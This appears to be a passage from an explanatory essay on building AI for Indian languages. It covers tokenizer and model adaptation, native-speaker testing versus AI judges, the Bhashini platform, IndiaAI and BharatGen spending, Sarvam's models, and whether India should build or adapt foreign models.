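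Speakers can contribute without waiting for these programmes. Volunteers have run a Wikipedia in Santali since 2018, and every article adds openly licensed Unicode text that any developer can use. Scholars can also draw on the Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages, which Medha Bhashika's *Resources for AI Development in Indian Languages* calls the largest repository of curated text and speech in these languages. The Central Institute of Indian Languages runs both the consortium and the page that makes this claim.

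### Changing the model

A developer with enough text can cut token costs by training a tokenizer on Indian scripts. This is easy for a new model but awkward for an existing one, because a model learns a list of numbers for each token during training. If the developer adds हिंदी as a new token, the model has no learned numbers for it. Developers commonly start with the average of the numbers for the fragments it replaces, then train on Hindi text until the model uses the new token well. Sarvam took this general approach with OpenHathi, a 2023 model that added Hindi tokens to Llama 2.

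Training an existing model further on an Indian language teaches it vocabulary, grammar and local facts, while keeping most of what it learned from English. *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* (2025), by Choudhury and colleagues, most of them based in Abu Dhabi, describes training Meta's Llama 3 on about 65 billion tokens of Hindi, less than half of one percent of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta had used to train the original. The resulting model beat other open models of similar size in Hindi. Developers usually mix in some English, because a model trained further only on Hindi gradually loses other skills.

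Adapting an existing model to Indian languages doesn't always work. On MILU, a set of Indian exam questions, models adapted to particular Indian languages did only slightly better than guessing, and general multilingual models beat them. The adapted models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, often built on Llama 2, which was trained on almost no Hindi. Adaptation works better when the original model already has some ability in the language. In 2025 Sarvam, which sells language technology, adapted a newer model from the French company Mistral and reported an average gain of 20% on Indian-language benchmarks in tests it ran itself.

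### Testing with native speakers

Testing can stop a developer from releasing a bad model or advertising a language that the model barely handles, although it doesn't improve the model itself. Many developers now let another AI model mark the answers, which is fast and cheap. *Pariksha* (2024), by Watts and colleagues at Microsoft and Karya, compared 90,000 judgments by native speakers on 30 models in ten Indian languages with 30,000 judgments by an AI model. The speakers and the AI model agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better, but less well when scoring a single answer, particularly in Bengali and Odia.

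AI judges have improved since 2024, but if a model writes a small language such as Santali poorly because it was trained on little of it, a similar model used as a judge will probably miss the mistakes.

Hiring native speakers to test a model is also affordable. Training needs millions of sentences, but a useful test needs perhaps a few hundred questions and a dozen people to mark the answers. A company that can't find enough Santali text to train on could still pay for that test and publish the score.

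### What Bhashini offers

The government launched Bhashini in 2022 under the National Language Translation Mission. Its mandate is to remove language barriers to digital services, according to the Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI Samudaye* (2026). It has an app, but most people use it through other services. A government department or company sends Bhashini a recording or text and gets back a transcript, a translation or synthetic speech. Bhashini can also read text from images and convert words from one script to another.

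The number of languages varies by service. At the Maha Kumbh festival in 2025, a Bhashini chatbot gave pilgrims directions and event information in 11 languages, Governance Now reports. SabhaSaar, which drafts minutes from recordings of village meetings, started with 13. eShram, the national register of informal workers, used Bhashini to expand from four languages to all 22 scheduled languages in January 2025. Translating a website's fixed menus is much easier than transcribing a noisy village meeting, which may be why eShram covers more languages.

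It is unclear how many people benefit. Officials often count use in "inferences", or single runs of a model. Answering one spoken question the way Jugalbandi did takes four runs of language software, besides the chatbot's own answer. A busy website can generate thousands of inferences without helping anyone who couldn't already read it. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau said that Bhashini and similar platforms were lowering language and literacy barriers in rural India. Testing that claim would require counting how many villagers completed a task, such as a pension application, with and without the software.

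Outside researchers can repeat the tests on some parts of Bhashini, because AI4Bharat has published translation and speech models, along with test results and much of the data. But AI4Bharat's own papers aren't independent reviews, since it works for Bhashini and receives funding from it.

In January 2026 Bhashini held a workshop with the non-profit Wadhwani AI to bring language experts, universities and civil society groups into its work. The Press Information Bureau described the aims as "participatory governance" and "shared ownership". Bhashini would make these aims more concrete by saying who gets a vote and whether a community can refuse particular uses of its recordings.

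Bhashini's choice of languages also deserves some scrutiny. Informatics' *International eGov Update April 2026* (2026) reports that Bhashini is helping to develop AI tools for Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Scholars may find these tools very useful, but the tools won't narrow the digital divide, because no community speaks Pali at home.

### Where the public money goes

The Press Information Bureau put India's investment in AI at more than ₹10,300 crore (103 billion rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion) in October 2025. The figure matches the five-year budget that the cabinet approved for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, so it may not reflect money actually spent. The mission's allocation for 2026–27 was ₹1,000 crore, half the amount budgeted the previous year.

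About 44% of the mission's five-year budget is for computing power, about 2% is for its dataset platform, and 0.2% is for safe and trusted AI, a line that could pay for testing. Bhashini has a separate budget, so India spends more on language data than these shares show, but the government still seems to find it easier to buy chips than to get good recordings of languages such as Santali.

The government has bought access to graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and by February 2026 developers could rent 38,000 of them at subsidised rates. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then promised 20,000 more within weeks, according to the Press Information Bureau. That promise is easy to check, but the number of chips doesn't show how many are used for Indian languages.

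BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, has received the largest grant for a language model, roughly ₹1,000 crore. It aims to build a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its first release, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained only on Hindi and English, with a quarter of the data in Hindi. Anyone can download it, but the licence for the chat version forbids commercial use, so a small company can't build a paid service on it. In February 2026 BharatGen introduced Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and is meant to cover all 22 scheduled languages. Param2 is less than 2% of the target size, although a smaller model is cheaper to run and may suit a village helpline better.

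Sarvam, a private company, got subsidised use of 4,096 high-end Nvidia chips. In early 2026 it released two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Their licence allows commercial use, so they are more useful to other businesses than Param-1. In Sarvam's own comparisons, they did better than similar models in Indian languages, but the company has an interest in that result.

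### Build Indian models or adapt foreign ones

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of India's biometric identity system, said in October 2024 that India should leave building huge models to Silicon Valley and use them to make small ones for Indian needs. He was speaking at an event held by Meta, which wants Indian developers to use its Llama models. Aravind Srinivas, who heads the AI search company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that India was wrong to neglect training its own models, though Perplexity soon released a search model built on Llama.

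Nilekani has the better case on cost. Sarvam's 4,096 chips are a large allocation for India, but Meta used up to 16,000 of the same kind to train its biggest Llama model in 2024. An Indian developer that starts from someone else's model benefits from that spending for free and can spend its own money on Indian text and speech.

The outside evidence on quality mostly favours foreign models too. In *Pariksha*, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 did best in most of the ten languages, ahead of models adapted by Indian developers. That comparison predates Sarvam's 2026 models, which may have narrowed the gap. Indian developers also have more reason to work on things foreign companies might ignore, such as rural phone calls or state welfare rules.

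The strongest reason for India to build its own AI is to keep control of the services it depends on. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. A state that ran its hospitals' translation through a foreign company's servers would face the same risk. It could also face higher prices if the companies now giving Indians free subscriptions start charging for them.

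But this argument applies much more strongly to renting a model than to adapting one. Once a developer has downloaded a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, no foreign company can switch the model off, though the developer may lose access to later versions. Building models in India doesn't remove foreign dependence either, since BharatGen and Sarvam both train on imported chips.

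Indian models don't necessarily do more for small languages. Param-1, a public project, learned only Hindi and English, while Sarvam-Translate, which Sarvam made in 2025 by adapting a small Google model, covers all 22 scheduled languages. Support for a language seems to depend on whether someone has collected text and speech in it, which the developer's nationality doesn't determine. Commercial companies in any country have little reason to do this for Bishnupriya Manipuri.

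Public money is probably best spent on open data and public tests for the languages that the market neglects, while most services use adapted foreign models for now. A smaller programme to train Indian models is still worth having, because it keeps the skills in the country and gives the government an alternative if a supplier withdraws. Google and OpenAI could also profit from the open data, including recordings that Indian taxpayers paid for, and the licence could reasonably require them to pay. But Bhili speakers who get usable answers from their phones would benefit just as much if the model were American.
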